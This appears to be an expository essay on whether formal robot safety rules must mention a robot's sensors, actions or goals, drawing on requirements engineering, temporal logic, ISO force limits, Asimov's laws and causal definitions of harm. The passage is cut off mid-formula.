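# Whether formal safety rules for robots depend on the robot's sensors and actions

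## What the question is and the terms it needs

A robot safety rule is a requirement on a robot's behaviour meant to keep people from harm. Some of these rules appear in laws and industrial standards, and others in the design documents of a single product. Engineers write a few of them in mathematical notation so that a computer can help check them. The most obvious rules, such as "Never strike a person", refer only to people and things. Software engineers and roboticists disagree about whether such a rule is adequate as it stands or must also refer to what the robot can sense, what it can do and what it is trying to achieve.

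Consider a delivery robot that carries parcels down an office corridor at 2 metres per second, under the rule "never strike a person". Somebody is standing in its way. Suppose the robot has a camera that picks out a person at 10 metres and brakes that stop it within 1 metre. It can keep its speed, brake late and still stop well short. Now suppose a cheaper robot, whose camera picks out a person only at 3 metres and which needs 4 metres to stop. At the same speed it will still be rolling when it reaches the person, however promptly it brakes. To keep the rule it has to drive slowly all the time, including down corridors that turn out to be empty, because by the time a person comes into view it is too late to start being careful. (How slowly is a calculation from sensing range, delay and braking.)

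The two robots have different sensors and different *action repertoires*. A robot's action repertoire is the set of actions it can take, including the limits on their force, speed and delay. The same rule, word for word, applies to both robots, but they must behave differently to follow it.

### Three statements that pass for one

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "rule" for three separate statements.

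A *world-level rule* is a safety requirement stated only in terms of people, objects and physical quantities, with no mention of the robot's sensors, actuators (its motors and brakes) or goals. "The robot never strikes a person" is a world-level rule because it refers to the robot only as a body that might hit another body.

The controller is the program that turns sensor readings into motor commands. A *controller specification* states what the controller must output for given inputs so that the world-level rule holds. For the cheaper robot, it might require the controller never to command more than 0.7 metres per second and to command full braking whenever the detector reports a person within 3 metres.

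An *assumption* is a statement about the environment, the sensors or the actuators that a safety proof takes as given. The proof for the cheaper robot assumes that its detector reports every person within 3 metres in at most a quarter of a second, and that its brakes slow it by at least half a metre per second every second, whatever the load. It also assumes that nobody walks towards the robot faster than 1.4 metres per second or steps out of a doorway less than 3 metres ahead.

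If $R$ is the rule, $S$ the specification and $A$ the assumptions taken together, the engineer's job is to establish

$$A \land S \Rightarrow R,$$

that is, whenever the assumptions hold and the controller meets its specification, nobody gets hit.

This division comes from software engineering. In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson defines a requirement as a desired relationship among phenomena of the environment, and a specification as a description of machine behaviour sufficient to achieve it. He allows a specification to refer only to phenomena that the machine shares with the environment, and to constrain only those that the machine controls. Under these restrictions, "never strike a person" cannot serve as a controller specification, because the controller has only a detector's report of whether a person is present, and that report may be wrong.

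The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a sheet of course definitions drawn from Jackson's work with Pamela Zave, defines the environment as the part of the real world relevant to the project, and the machine as the computer-based machine that the project will build and connect to the environment. These definitions leave it slightly unclear where a robot's body belongs, a problem that does not arise for an ordinary computer program. Wheels and brakes are physical parts, not code, so it is probably cleanest to count only the controller as the machine and the rest of the robot as part of the environment. Facts about the brakes then belong among the assumptions, along with facts about how fast people walk.

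The answer depends on which of the three statements is meant. A world-level rule can leave out the robot's sensors and actions, but a controller specification has to refer to them because it describes only the controller's inputs and outputs. The assumptions also have to mention the sensors and actuators, and should include how well they work.

A landing accident at Warsaw in 1993 illustrates the difference between the statements. Ladkin (2010), in *Securing the Interface*, describes a type of airliner whose ground spoilers deploy automatically after touchdown once a switch in the landing gear registers enough weight. These wing panels reduce lift and put the aircraft's weight onto its wheels. The spoilers were meant to deploy once the aircraft had landed, but the automation was required to deploy them when the switch registered enough weight. This design assumed that an aircraft on the runway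 presses hard enough on its wheels. At Warsaw it did not for some seconds, so the spoilers failed to deploy on touchdown and the wheel brakes worked less well than they should have. Nothing in Ladkin's account suggests that the automation departed from its specification.

Goals are harder to place in this scheme. Ladkin imagines a robot servant that pours hot coffee on someone's head, and gives two broad reasons why it might. It may mistake the space where the head is for the space where it expects a cup, or its program may direct it to pour there. A world-level rule against scalding people prohibits both without mentioning the robot's goal. But fixing the first problem requires better perception, while fixing the second requires a different program.

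### What makes a rule formal, and what a proof proves

A rule is formal when it stands in a language with fixed grammar and fixed meaning, so that a complete record of events either satisfies it or does not, and nobody's judgement enters. Temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds over time, is a common choice. The corridor rule becomes

$$\Box\,\neg\,\mathit{strike},$$

which reads "at every moment, no strike". The box and the negation sign have exact meanings. The word *strike* does not get one from the logic; somebody has to say in ordinary language which events in the corridor count. The Waterloo sheet's term for such a sentence is a designation, an informal description of what a basic formal term refers to in the environment. Every formal rule about the physical world rests on a few of these, and a proof can be flawless while the designation is poor. (Does a person who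 walks into a parked robot count as struck? The formula has no answer to that.)

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for writing such statements and checking systems against them. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, surveyed their use on robots. They found, for example, that researchers had used temporal logic in work on certifying pilotless aircraft, and a logic for systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions in work on the navigation of a ground vehicle. They argue for these methods because testing and simulation alone cannot ensure that an autonomous robot is correct, or supply enough evidence to certify it. Even after a thousand trips down the corridor without incident, the robot may meet a person who comes round the corner at an angle that nobody tested.

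A proof of safety covers every trip on which its assumptions hold, including trips nobody thought of. It establishes only the implication $A \land S \Rightarrow R$, so "proved safe" always means "proved safe if the assumptions hold". If a cleaner mops the corridor and the brakes now slow the robot by 0.3 metres per second each second, when the proof assumed 0.5, the proof is still mathematically correct but does not apply to what happens that afternoon.

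Because the rule concerns bodies in a corridor, such a proof must also cover the *closed loop* rather than the program alone. The closed loop consists of the controller, its sensors, its actuators and the environment, each affecting the next. Braking changes the robot's position, which changes the next camera image, which changes the next command. A controller whose every output looks sensible can still bring the robot into a situation where no output can prevent a violation, as happens when the cheaper robot drives at 2 metres per second towards a person it cannot yet detect.

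A *safety* property, in the technical sense, requires that something bad never happens, such as a robot striking a person. A *liveness* property requires that something good eventually happens, such as a parcel arriving. A finite recording can show that the robot violated the safety property, because nothing it does after a collision can undo the collision, but no finite recording can show that it violated the liveness property, because the parcel might still arrive later. "The parcel arrives within ten minutes" counts as a safety property, even though it has nothing to do with preventing harm, because it is definitively violated if the parcel hasn't arrived when the ten minutes are up.

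Safety and liveness requirements are in tension. A robot that never leaves its charging station satisfies the corridor rule because it strikes nobody, so engineers have to state liveness separately or they may get such a robot. Ladkin reports that German non-state railways use a purely spoken protocol, laid down in administrative law, to dispatch trains on lightly used single-track lines without signals. Safety requires that dispatched trains do not collide, and liveness requires that every dispatch eventually succeeds. When Bernd Sieker modelled the protocol step by step for his doctoral thesis, he found unfinished states that it did not explicitly require anyone to leave. Staff who followed the text exactly could remain in one of those states forever, so the trains would not collide but the dispatch would never succeed. Sieker supplied the missing steps using some interpretation and common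 sense, which human dispatchers have but engineers would have to build into a controller.

Many robots now run on a *learned controller*, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training instead of hand-written rules. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the network's outputs score well on examples or in simulated runs. An engineer can search a hand-written program for the line that makes the robot brake at 3 metres, but a network has no such line. Any braking behaviour that training produced is spread across the numbers, and reading them one by one will not reveal whether it also works for a person in a wheelchair. The rule and the specification can stay the same, but showing that the controller meets the specification becomes much harder.

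### Asimov's First Law and its amendment

The best-known world-level rule is Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from his 1942 short story "Runaround". It begins "A robot may not injure a human being" and also forbids the robot to allow a human being to come to harm through inaction. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, treats Asimov's stories as a thought experiment in design and asks whether such rules could control real machines.

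Neither clause of Asimov's First Law mentions a sensor or a motor, but the second depends on the robot's abilities through the verb "allow", because a robot can only allow harm that it could have prevented. Whether a robot that stands by while a shelf falls on someone has broken the law depends on its reach, strength and speed. Clarke notes that in Asimov's stories the First Law stops applying when a robot knows it cannot prevent the harm, so the robot does not destroy itself in a futile rescue. This sensible result depends on the robot's presumed skill at analysing its own options because, as Clarke also observes, the text of the law does not produce it.

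The first clause is clearer, but one of the stories shows a problem with it too. Robots keep "rescuing" people whose work exposes them to short and fairly harmless doses of gamma radiation, so officials obtain robots without the inaction clause. Clarke repeats Asimov's warning that such a robot could drop a heavy weight towards a person, knowing that it is fast and strong enough to catch it, and then be free to let it fall. Letting go is harmless if the robot is quick enough to catch the weight and intends to, but for a slow robot it is as good as hitting the person. A rule that sorts single acts into allowed and forbidden therefore has to take into account what the robot can do next, while a rule about outcomes, such as "no falling weight hits a person", does not.

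Asimov later made the First Law depend on what the robot knows. In *The Naked Sun*, first serialised in 1956, the detective Elijah Baley points out that a robot can break the law without knowing it. For example, someone could order it to add a substance to a drink without telling it that the substance is poison. A murderer could also divide the job among several robots so that none knows enough to recognise the crime. Baley restates the law to say that a robot "may do nothing that, to its knowledge, will harm a human being", and he adds "knowingly" before "allow" in the clause about inaction.

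A robot can always obey the amended law, at least as far as it knows, but the law is far weaker. In the corridor, a robot with a dead camera that runs into one person after another complies, since to its knowledge nobody was there. A manufacturer could improve compliance by fitting worse sensors. Putting the information about what the robot can detect in the assumptions instead does not weaken the rule. If the assumptions state that the detector reports every person within 3 metres, a dead camera makes that assumption false and the proof useless, but the collision still breaches the rule. Baley's wording suits his interest in how someone could use a robot as an unwitting weapon, but it is a poor requirement for protecting the person in the corridor.

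### Whether a rule should describe only the world

One school holds that requirements should not mention the machine. Zave, who developed the framework with Jackson, summarises their 1997 paper by saying of the environment that, for requirements, "it is the only thing". In robot safety, people in a corridor care about whether a robot hits them, whatever its camera's frame rate. A rule that mentions only those people still applies when the robot is replaced, and it lets a buyer hold two competing robots to the same standard. This school puts facts about what the machine can do into the specification and the assumptions, and then requires an argument that connects them to the rule. van Lamsweerde discusses such satisfaction arguments in *From Worlds to Machines*, using a car's handbrake controller as an example. No sensor measures a driver's wish to pull away, so the controller has to rely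 on some signal, and somebody has to defend the assumption that the signal corresponds to the wish.

Critics answer that a rule which leaves out the robot's abilities cannot be obeyed or checked. Clarke points out that a robot must be able to tell humans from robots before any clause of the First Law applies. No robot does this without error. A detector that relies on heat or movement works only where those cues distinguish people from other things, and a robot has no independent way to find out that its internal picture of its surroundings has become wrong. Ladkin makes ability a design criterion. No state may arise in which a safety-related decision or action demands more reasoning, decision-making or executive capability than the agent has. He applies this to people as well as machines. In 2008, a British Airways Boeing 777 lost thrust in both engines a few hundred feet above the ground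 at Heathrow. The pilots had very little time and very little information, and Ladkin thinks the situation may well have violated his criterion. He concedes that the criterion cannot protect against failures that no designer anticipated.

Some roboticists take the criticism further and object to addressing the rules to the robot. The law treats a robot as a product, and after an accident people look for whoever built it, set it up or failed to stop it. One proposed replacement for the First Law therefore forbids humans to deploy a robot unless the robot and the people who work with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. On this view, a rule addressed to the robot obscures the responsibility of the people who chose its camera and brakes and who knew, or should have known, their limits.

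The critics are right that nobody can test a robot against "never strike a person" using that sentence alone, but this does not mean the missing facts belong in the rule. Ladkin's criterion, for instance, is a condition on the whole situation in which a robot works, and it can be used with a world-level rule without changing the rule's wording. Similarly, the proposal to bind the deployers changes who is accountable for the rule, but the rule can still be about people and collisions.

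The two sides disagree mainly about rules that no available robot can keep. For example, if someone steps out of a doorway half a metre in front of the robot, no brakes on the market can stop it in time. A critic would say that the rule asked for the impossible and should have said "where the robot is able". Jackson's scheme makes it harder to weaken the rule this way. The argument from $A$ and $S$ to $R$ visibly fails, so somebody has to slow the robot to a crawl near doors, fit the doors with a warning light, or openly adopt a weaker rule and defend it to the people who use the corridor. If the rule already included "where the robot is able", the robot would comply without any changes, and nobody would have to choose among these options.

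## Writing the rule in terms of people and objects

### Two corridor rules in temporal logic

The formula $\Box\,\neg\,\mathit{strike}$ is written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation that the computer scientist Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. LTL combines atomic propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each moment, using "not", "and", "or" and "implies". *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists four operators that deal with time: "always" ($\Box$), "eventually" ($\Diamond$), "at the next moment" ($\bigcirc$) and "until" ($\mathcal{U}$).

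Suppose the delivery robot must keep out of the lift doorway while anyone is standing in it. In LTL the rule is

$$\Box(\mathit{person} \Rightarrow \neg\,\mathit{robot}),$$

where *person* means that somebody is in the doorway and *robot* means that the robot is. The brackets matter. Without them, $\Box$ would apply only to *person*, and the formula would mean "if the doorway is occupied at every moment from now on, the robot is not in it now". Since every doorway is empty sometimes, any robot would satisfy that. Manganaris and colleagues use a similar rule for an office robot that must stay out of a conference room while people are using it.

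Plain LTL has no clock and no measurements, so it cannot express "slow down promptly when somebody is near". Signal temporal logic (STL) adds both. Its atomic propositions compare a measured quantity with a threshold, and its temporal operators carry time intervals. Let $d$ be the distance in metres from the robot to the nearest person, and $v$ the robot's speed in metres per second. The rule "whenever a person is within 1.2 metres, the robot's speed drops to 0.3 metres per second or less within one second" becomes, for the first three seconds of a run,

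$$\Box_{[0,3]}\bigl(d < 1.2 \Rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,1]}\,(v \le 0.3)\bigr).$$

STL can also give a run a *robustness value*, which measures by how much the run keeps or breaks the rule. The value is positive if the run keeps the rule and negative if it breaks it. The usual calculation starts with the margin by which each measurement clears its threshold. "Or" takes the larger of two margins and "and" takes the smaller. "Eventually" takes the largest margin in its interval and "always" takes the smallest. "If a person is near, the robot slows" means the same as "no person is near, or the robot slows", so its value is the larger of the distance margin and the speed margin.

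Here is a run in which the robot brakes for somebody standing still, with one measurement per second.

| Time (s) | $d$ (m) | $v$ (m/s) | Distance margin, $d - 1.2$ | Best speed margin, $0.3 - v$, within one second | Larger margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 1.2 | 1.9 | −0.9 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
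| 4 | 0.5 | 0.0 | | | |

The smallest entry in the last column is 0.1, so the robot narrowly kept the rule. If it had still been moving at 0.4 metres per second at the third second, the value would have been −0.1. Because 0.7 in that column is a distance and 0.1 is a speed, measuring distance in centimetres could change which moment counts as the worst. The value also covers only the measured moments.

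None of this requires access to the robot's camera or program. A ceiling camera could supply both columns of measurements. In *SAFE-SMART*, Sanano, An and colleagues (2025) use this to let a regulator test a learned controller without seeing inside it. They recorded 100 runs of a controller trained to drive in the video game *Mario Kart* and checked them against STL rules. One rule required the car to return to the track within 60 time steps of leaving it. At first, 8% of runs complied. After the designers changed the training rewards, 99% did, but the worst run scored −19 both before and after. An average would hide that run, which would matter most if the rule were about hitting people.

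### Limits on what a body can take

Somebody still has to decide which contacts count as a strike. For factory robots that work beside people, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) answered in newtons. Its technical specification ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016 and now part of the 2025 edition of the robot safety standard ISO 10218, limits the force and pressure that a contact may put on each region of the body. The 2016 text allows 140 newtons on the chest and 65 on the face when the robot presses on the person or traps them. The corresponding pressure limits are 120 newtons per square centimetre at the breastbone and 110 at the jaw muscle. For a brief bump from which the person can recoil, the chest limits double. (A designer should check these figures against the 2025 edition before relying on them.)

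ISO wrote these limits for factories, but they show how to make the corridor rule more exact. "The robot never presses on anyone's chest with more than 140 newtons" becomes

$$\Box\,(F_{\mathit{chest}} \le 140).$$

This is still a world-level rule, because the threshold depends on the person's chest and is the same whether the robot weighs 20 kilograms or 200. The rule also permits gentle contact, which "never strike a person" might forbid.

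The robot's own properties enter when an engineer works out how fast it may go. A simple model treats the robot and the chest as two masses with a spring between them. If a robot of mass $m_R$ rolls at speed $v$ into somebody who is standing still, the peak force is

$$F = v\sqrt{\mu k}, \qquad \mu = \left(\frac{1}{m_R} + \frac{1}{m_H}\right)^{-1},$$

where $m_H$ is the mass behind the chest and $k$ is the chest's stiffness. Take $m_H$ as 40 kilograms and $k$ as 25,000 newtons per metre. To stay under 280 newtons, the doubled limit for a brief bump, an empty robot of 20 kilograms can travel at up to about 0.48 metres per second. The same robot loaded to 60 kilograms can travel at only about 0.36. The speed cap belongs in the controller specification and has to change with the load, while the rule stays as it was.

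### Weld and Etzioni's planner

A robot that plans ahead needs a way to check its plans against the rule before it acts. In *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) considered having the robot prove in a general temporal logic that each action was harmless, but judged this computationally intractable. They instead built a more limited language for classical planning. A classical planner has a list of facts about the world and a list of actions, each of which makes some facts true and others false. It searches for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal.

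One of their examples is a construction robot that fills a pothole as ordered and leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. Another is a software agent that frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files. To prevent such results, they define two kinds of condition. The first, *dont-disturb*, forbids an agent ever to make a given statement false. If $W_0$ is the initial state of the world and $W_j$ the state after the $j$-th action, a plan satisfies dont-disturb($C$) when

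$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta, \text{ then } W_j \models C\theta \quad \text{for every } j \text{ and } \theta.$$

The symbol $\models$ means that the statement holds in that state, and $\theta$ picks out the particular objects it is about. If $C$ is "this fire exit is clear", the robot must not block any exit that was clear at the start, but an exit that was already blocked does not violate the condition. Dont-disturb conditions can never contradict one another, because a robot that does nothing satisfies them all.

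The second kind, *restore*, is weaker. It lets the agent make a statement false along the way, as long as the statement is true again at the end. A robot may move a trolley to get past if it puts the trolley back. It may also leave the trolley in its new position if its goal requires that, since orders override restore conditions but not dont-disturb conditions.

Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares each effect of the action with each dont-disturb condition and works out when the effect would violate it. Suppose the software agent must keep every file either on disk or backed up on tape, and it considers deleting a paper. That would violate the condition if the paper is not on tape. The planner then has four possible repairs:

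- *Disavow*: accept the action because its effect was already true at the start. Here that fails, because the paper still exists.
- *Confront*: if the effect happens only in certain circumstances, make sure that those circumstances do not arise. That fails too, because deletion always removes the file.
- *Evade*: make the rest of the condition true, in this case by copying the paper to tape first.
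- *Refuse*: drop the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

In the corridor, confronting would work for a swing door that hits anyone standing behind it. The planner would add the subgoal that nobody is behind the door when the robot pushes. Each comparison is quick, taking time proportional to the number of effects multiplied by the length of the condition. The planner handles restore conditions after it has a safe plan, by adding clean-up goals and abandoning any that it cannot achieve. This can leave a mess that a different plan would have avoided, because the planner chose its main actions without considering tidiness.

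The method assumes that the agent has complete and correct information about the initial state, that nothing else changes the world, and that each action has entirely predictable effects. Weld and Etzioni state these assumptions openly and end by asking how to weaken two of them, the static world and complete information.

Without complete information, the robot at the swing door cannot tell whether anyone is behind it. Classical planners typically store the facts that are true and treat everything else as false. A planner that did this would conclude that nobody was there and push the door into someone it had not detected. A more cautious planner would have to look first or refuse to push the door, so its behaviour would depend on what its sensors could detect, even though "nobody is behind the door" is a statement about people and objects.

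The assumption that only the agent changes the world matters even more for how the rule is written. The formal definition of dont-disturb compares two states of the world without referring to the agent. Any difference between them is treated as the agent's doing, because nothing else could have caused it. If other people use the corridor, one of them may block the fire exit while the robot is delivering a parcel on another floor, and the robot's plan would then violate the condition as defined.

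A robot that tries to avoid such violations may interfere with people. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022) repeat a warning by Amodei and colleagues that an agent penalised for any change from the initial state will resist changes that others make. They point out that this flaw is easy to miss in classical planning, which usually assumes there are no other actors. A restore condition has the same problem. If somebody opens a window for air, a robot told to restore closed windows would close it.

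Weld and Etzioni do not want their agent to tidy up after others. They suggest adding an argument to each condition to name whose actions it covers, with "self" for the agent alone and "everyone" for all agents. So once other people can act, the rule has to name the agent to keep its intended meaning. They also warn that an agent that polices everyone does not know what other people are trying to achieve or when they have finished, and that users would probably find it extremely annoying.

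Another approach is to write the rule in terms of what other people can still do. Klassen and colleagues count it as a side effect when a plan leaves another agent unable to reach a goal it could reach before. In their example, a robot truck leaks oil on every square it crosses, and animals cannot enter an oily square. The direct route to its factory cuts the animals off from three goals. A route on which the truck cleans up some of its oil cuts them off from only one. The corridor version might be "after the robot parks, a person in a wheelchair can still reach the lift". This rule depends on the person's action repertoire, not the robot's. Klassen and colleagues' method has the robot finish before anyone else moves, so it does not cover somebody who steps out while the robot is passing.

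The assumption of predictable effects is easier to relax. In *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) respond to Weld and Etzioni using Markov decision processes, in which an action can have several outcomes, each with its own probability. They add constraints that forbid or require certain behaviours, and prove that their algorithm enforces them. But an ordinary Markov decision process still requires the current state to be known, so the person behind the door remains a problem.

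### What "injure" adds

If someone trips and falls against a parked robot, the force on their chest may exceed 140 newtons and break the ISO-style rule, but few people would say the robot injured that person. An engineer could add an exception for a robot that has already stopped, but the word "injure" seems to make one unnecessary, because it means causing harm, not merely being present when harm occurs.

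Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, show why a record of outcomes cannot show whether an action caused harm. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rates are the same, but doctors prefer the first treatment because it harms no one. The second harms 10% of patients, since half of the 20% it kills would have survived untreated.

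Their definition compares what happened with what would have happened under a *default action*. Leaving out the terms for context, the harm done by action $a$ is

$$h = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\max\{0,\; U(\bar a) - U(a)\}\bigr],$$

where $U(a)$ is how well off the person actually ended up, $U(\bar a)$ is how well off they would have been under the default action $\bar a$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over what might have happened, given what did. A robustness value needs only a recording of the run, but this calculation also needs a causal model of an event that never took place.

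Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. They say that an action harms a person if two conditions hold:

- H1: the person ends up below the default level.
- H2: for some alternative action, doing what the agent did instead of that alternative caused the person to have this outcome instead of a better one.

The action *strictly* harms the person if, for the same alternative, a further condition holds:

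- H3: the alternative would not actually have left the person worse off.

H2 uses a technical definition of causation that lets us hold some facts fixed as they actually were when we consider a different action. This handles cases where a second threat would have caused the harm if the first had not.

The main example is an autonomous car that finds a stationary car ahead on a highway. It will crash in 8 seconds, which is too soon for the driver, Bob, to be alerted, because the car's designers allow him 10 seconds to react. The car steers into the safety fence, and Bob suffers a minor injury. His outcome has the value 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car. The default value is 1.

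Suppose first that the car could only do nothing or steer into the fence. H1 holds because 0.5 is below 1. H2 also holds. The car did not hit the stationary car, and if that fact stays fixed while the car no longer steers into the fence, Bob is unhurt. But H3 fails because doing nothing would actually have led to the worse crash, with a value of 0. The car therefore harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

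Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved around the obstacle. If the list of actions includes "alert Bob" and he is right about his driving, alerting him would have given him 1 instead of 0.5, so H3 holds and the car strictly harmed him. The crash and the injury are the same, but the verdict changes because the car had another action available.

The formula of Richens and colleagues gives a similar result. The harm is $\max\{0,\, 0 - 0.5\} = 0$ if the default is to do nothing, and $\max\{0,\, 1 - 0.5\} = 0.5$ if the default is to alert Bob.

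Suppose two delivery robots in the corridor lose their brakes on a ramp. To avoid running straight into a man, each steers into a parked trolley, which bruises his shin. Only one robot has a horn, and the man would have stepped aside if the robot had sounded it. By the definition of Beckers and colleagues, the robot with the horn strictly harmed him and the robot without one did not. On its own, a rule against strict harm would therefore give manufacturers a reason to leave out the horn.

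The two groups disagree about which default to use. Beckers and colleagues object that if the default action is whatever medical guidelines recommend, a doctor who follows them does no harm, even when the patient has a rare and terrible reaction to the drug. Richens and colleagues reply that nobody has to choose that default, and that someone who wants to know whether the drug itself did harm should compare it with no treatment. This answers the objection, but it leaves a rule against "harm" incomplete until somebody states the comparison. Both groups accept this and regard the flexibility as a strength. For a rule that a manufacturer must follow, it looks more like a gap, since the manufacturer could choose the default that suits it.

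Later definitions of harm are also comparative. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) measures harm against a baseline decision, and *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the harm of one action relative to another. The second paper also shows that an average is not enough, because an action can be better for people on average and still leave many individuals worse off than the alternative would have.

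### What "through inaction" adds

The inaction clause of Asimov's First Law depends more directly on the agent. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) gives the example of a robot that predicts a person is walking towards danger. Its planner proposes points where it could intercept the person, and the robot ranks them by how far each keeps the person from the danger. A slower robot would have fewer points to choose from, or none. *AutoRT* (2024), which gives written rules to robots that run on general-purpose AI models, drops the inaction clause, partly because the robots' agency is limited.

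Formal definitions of harm can wrongly blame an agent for failing to do the impossible. Richens and colleagues describe a soldier drowning in a river while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer does not. The officer stays where he is, and the soldier dies, as he would have either way. Under the definition of Beckers and colleagues, the officer harmed him. Their notion of causation lets us suppose that the officer attempts the rescue and the first sharpshooter still does not fire, in which case the soldier lives. A robot judged by this standard could break the First Law by standing still when nothing it did would have helped. Comparing what would actually have happened under each action avoids this result.

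The choice of default also decides whether standing by counts as harm. Richens and colleagues say that a passer-by with no duty of care who leaves a patient untreated has failed to benefit the patient, because the default for a passer-by is to do nothing. A doctor whose guidelines require treatment has harmed the same patient by the same inaction. A delivery robot is probably more like the passer-by, and a robot that a hospital bought to catch falling patients is more like the doctor. The difference depends on what people have assigned the robots to do, not on their bodies or sensors.

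An engineer who wants to keep "injure" in a world-level rule could require that nobody end up worse off than if the robot had not been in the corridor. This comparison still needs a causal model, but it does not depend on whether the robot has a horn. It cannot work for "through inaction", because a robot that watches a shelf fall on somebody leaves them as badly off as they would have been without it. To count that as a breach, the rule must compare the robot's inaction with a rescue that this robot could have carried out.

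## Deciding whether the rule must mention the robot's task or intentions

### Safety conditions that ignore the task

The delivery robot may carry parcels this month and collect recycling the next. The rule "Never strike a person" applies to both jobs because it doesn't mention the robot's task. If the proof behind the rule doesn't depend on the task either, the designer can change the task without redoing the proof. For example, the cheaper robot's speed cap and braking rule do not depend on where it is going or why. Engineers often put such conditions into a safety filter, a component that checks every proposed command regardless of its purpose.

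The alternative is to engineer safety separately for each goal. Weld and Etzioni argue that this fails for a general-purpose agent, because the designer would have to analyze the agent's interactions with its surroundings again for every goal. Users also differ about what counts as harm, so the designer would have to repeat the work for each user. Dont-disturb conditions avoid this because their definition contains no goal.

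The definition of a restore condition does contain one. If $G$ is the goal and $W_n$ is the state of the world after the last action, a plan satisfies restore($C$) when

$$\text{if } W_0 \models C\theta, \text{ then } W_n \models C\theta \ \text{ or } \ G \models \neg C\theta.$$

The last part lets orders override the condition. Suppose $C$ is "the lift door is clear" and a robot leaves a trolley in front of the lift. The robot has broken the condition if its order was to deliver a parcel, but not if its order was to bring the trolley there. A rule about tidiness seems to need to mention the robot's goal, but a rule about injury does not, since few people would want an order to excuse an injury.

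A new job can still make the proof's assumptions false, for instance if the robot switches from carrying parcels to carrying recycling that weighs more. The designer then has to recheck the assumptions but can keep the same rule.

The main cost of ignoring the task is that it permits the robot that never leaves its charging station. The liveness requirement that rules this robot out does mention the task:

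$$\Box(\mathit{order} \Rightarrow \Diamond\,\mathit{delivered}).$$

No robot can guarantee this if somebody stands in the corridor for ever, so the requirement needs an assumption about people:

$$\Box\Diamond\,\mathit{clear} \;\Rightarrow\; \Box(\mathit{order} \Rightarrow \Diamond\,\mathit{delivered}).$$

The symbols $\Box\Diamond$ mean "again and again, without end". If *clear* means that nothing is in the corridor, the robot can park there permanently, which makes the assumption false and so satisfies the requirement without delivering anything. If it means that no people are in the corridor, a gap of five seconds counts, but the cheaper robot needs 40 seconds to travel 28 metres. So *clear* has to mean "free of people for long enough to get through", which depends on the robot's speed. The liveness requirement therefore mentions the task and, indirectly, the robot's abilities, while the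 safety rule mentions neither.

### Tasks that require contact

"Never cut a person" would stop a surgical robot from operating, and a strict limit on pressing would make a massage robot useless. One repair is to add an exception for the robot's purpose, such as "unless it is performing surgery". That is too generous, because a surgical robot that slips and cuts a healthy artery is still performing surgery. It is better to refer to what people have agreed:

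$$\Box\,\forall x\,\bigl(\mathit{cut}(x) \Rightarrow \mathit{agreed}(x)\bigr),$$

where $x$ is any piece of tissue and $\mathit{agreed}(x)$ means that the surgeon has marked it for cutting with the patient's consent. The task has changed the rule, since a delivery robot needs no such exception. But the change refers to the surgeon and the patient, and says nothing of what the robot is trying to do, so this is still a world-level rule. For a massage robot, the rule could cap the force on each part of the back at the level the client chose, with a medical limit above that.

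The industrial robot standard ISO 10218 excludes uses such as surgery and healthcare, according to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a guide from the American standards institute ANSI. Within factories, however, the 2025 edition gives the task more weight than the 2011 edition did. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. The 2011 edition described collaborative operation as a state in which purpose-designed robots work with a person. The 2025 edition drops the term "collaborative robot" and treats collaboration as a property of the application only, which includes the robot system, the workpiece, the task program and any supporting machines. Packaging News' *What's in a name?* quotes part 2 of the standard: "Only the application can be developed, verified, and validated as a collaborative application."

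A bump from a robot arm may be harmless when the arm is handing a worker foam blocks, but the same bump at the same speed may cut the worker's arm when the robot is handing over sheets of glass with bare edges. A manufacturer who sells the arm as "collaborative" cannot know which job the buyer intends it for.

The manufacturer's part of the standard still classifies robots regardless of their task. Hartmann and colleagues report that a robot belongs to Class I if its moving arm weighs at most 10 kilograms, exerts at most 50 newtons and moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second. Its safety functions then have to meet a lower reliability requirement than those of a larger or faster robot. But whoever integrates the arm into a workplace has to assess the whole application.

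The underlying safety rule still doesn't need to mention the task. "No worker suffers a cut" applies whether the robot handles foam or glass. The workpiece matters when proving that a particular installation satisfies the rule, so it belongs among the proof's assumptions. I think ISO's change is best read as a warning against proofs that omit it.

### Verifying what the robot chooses

A program can also satisfy a property about its own decisions. In *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (2013), Michael Fisher, Louise Dennis and Matt Webster argue that engineers can verify what an agent chooses given its beliefs, but not what then happens in the world. The world is too varied to model completely, but an agent program with explicit beliefs and goals has a limited number of cases to check.

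For the corridor, a property of this kind might be

$$\Box\bigl(\mathbf{B}\,\mathit{person} \Rightarrow \neg\,\mathbf{I}\,\mathit{advance}\bigr),$$

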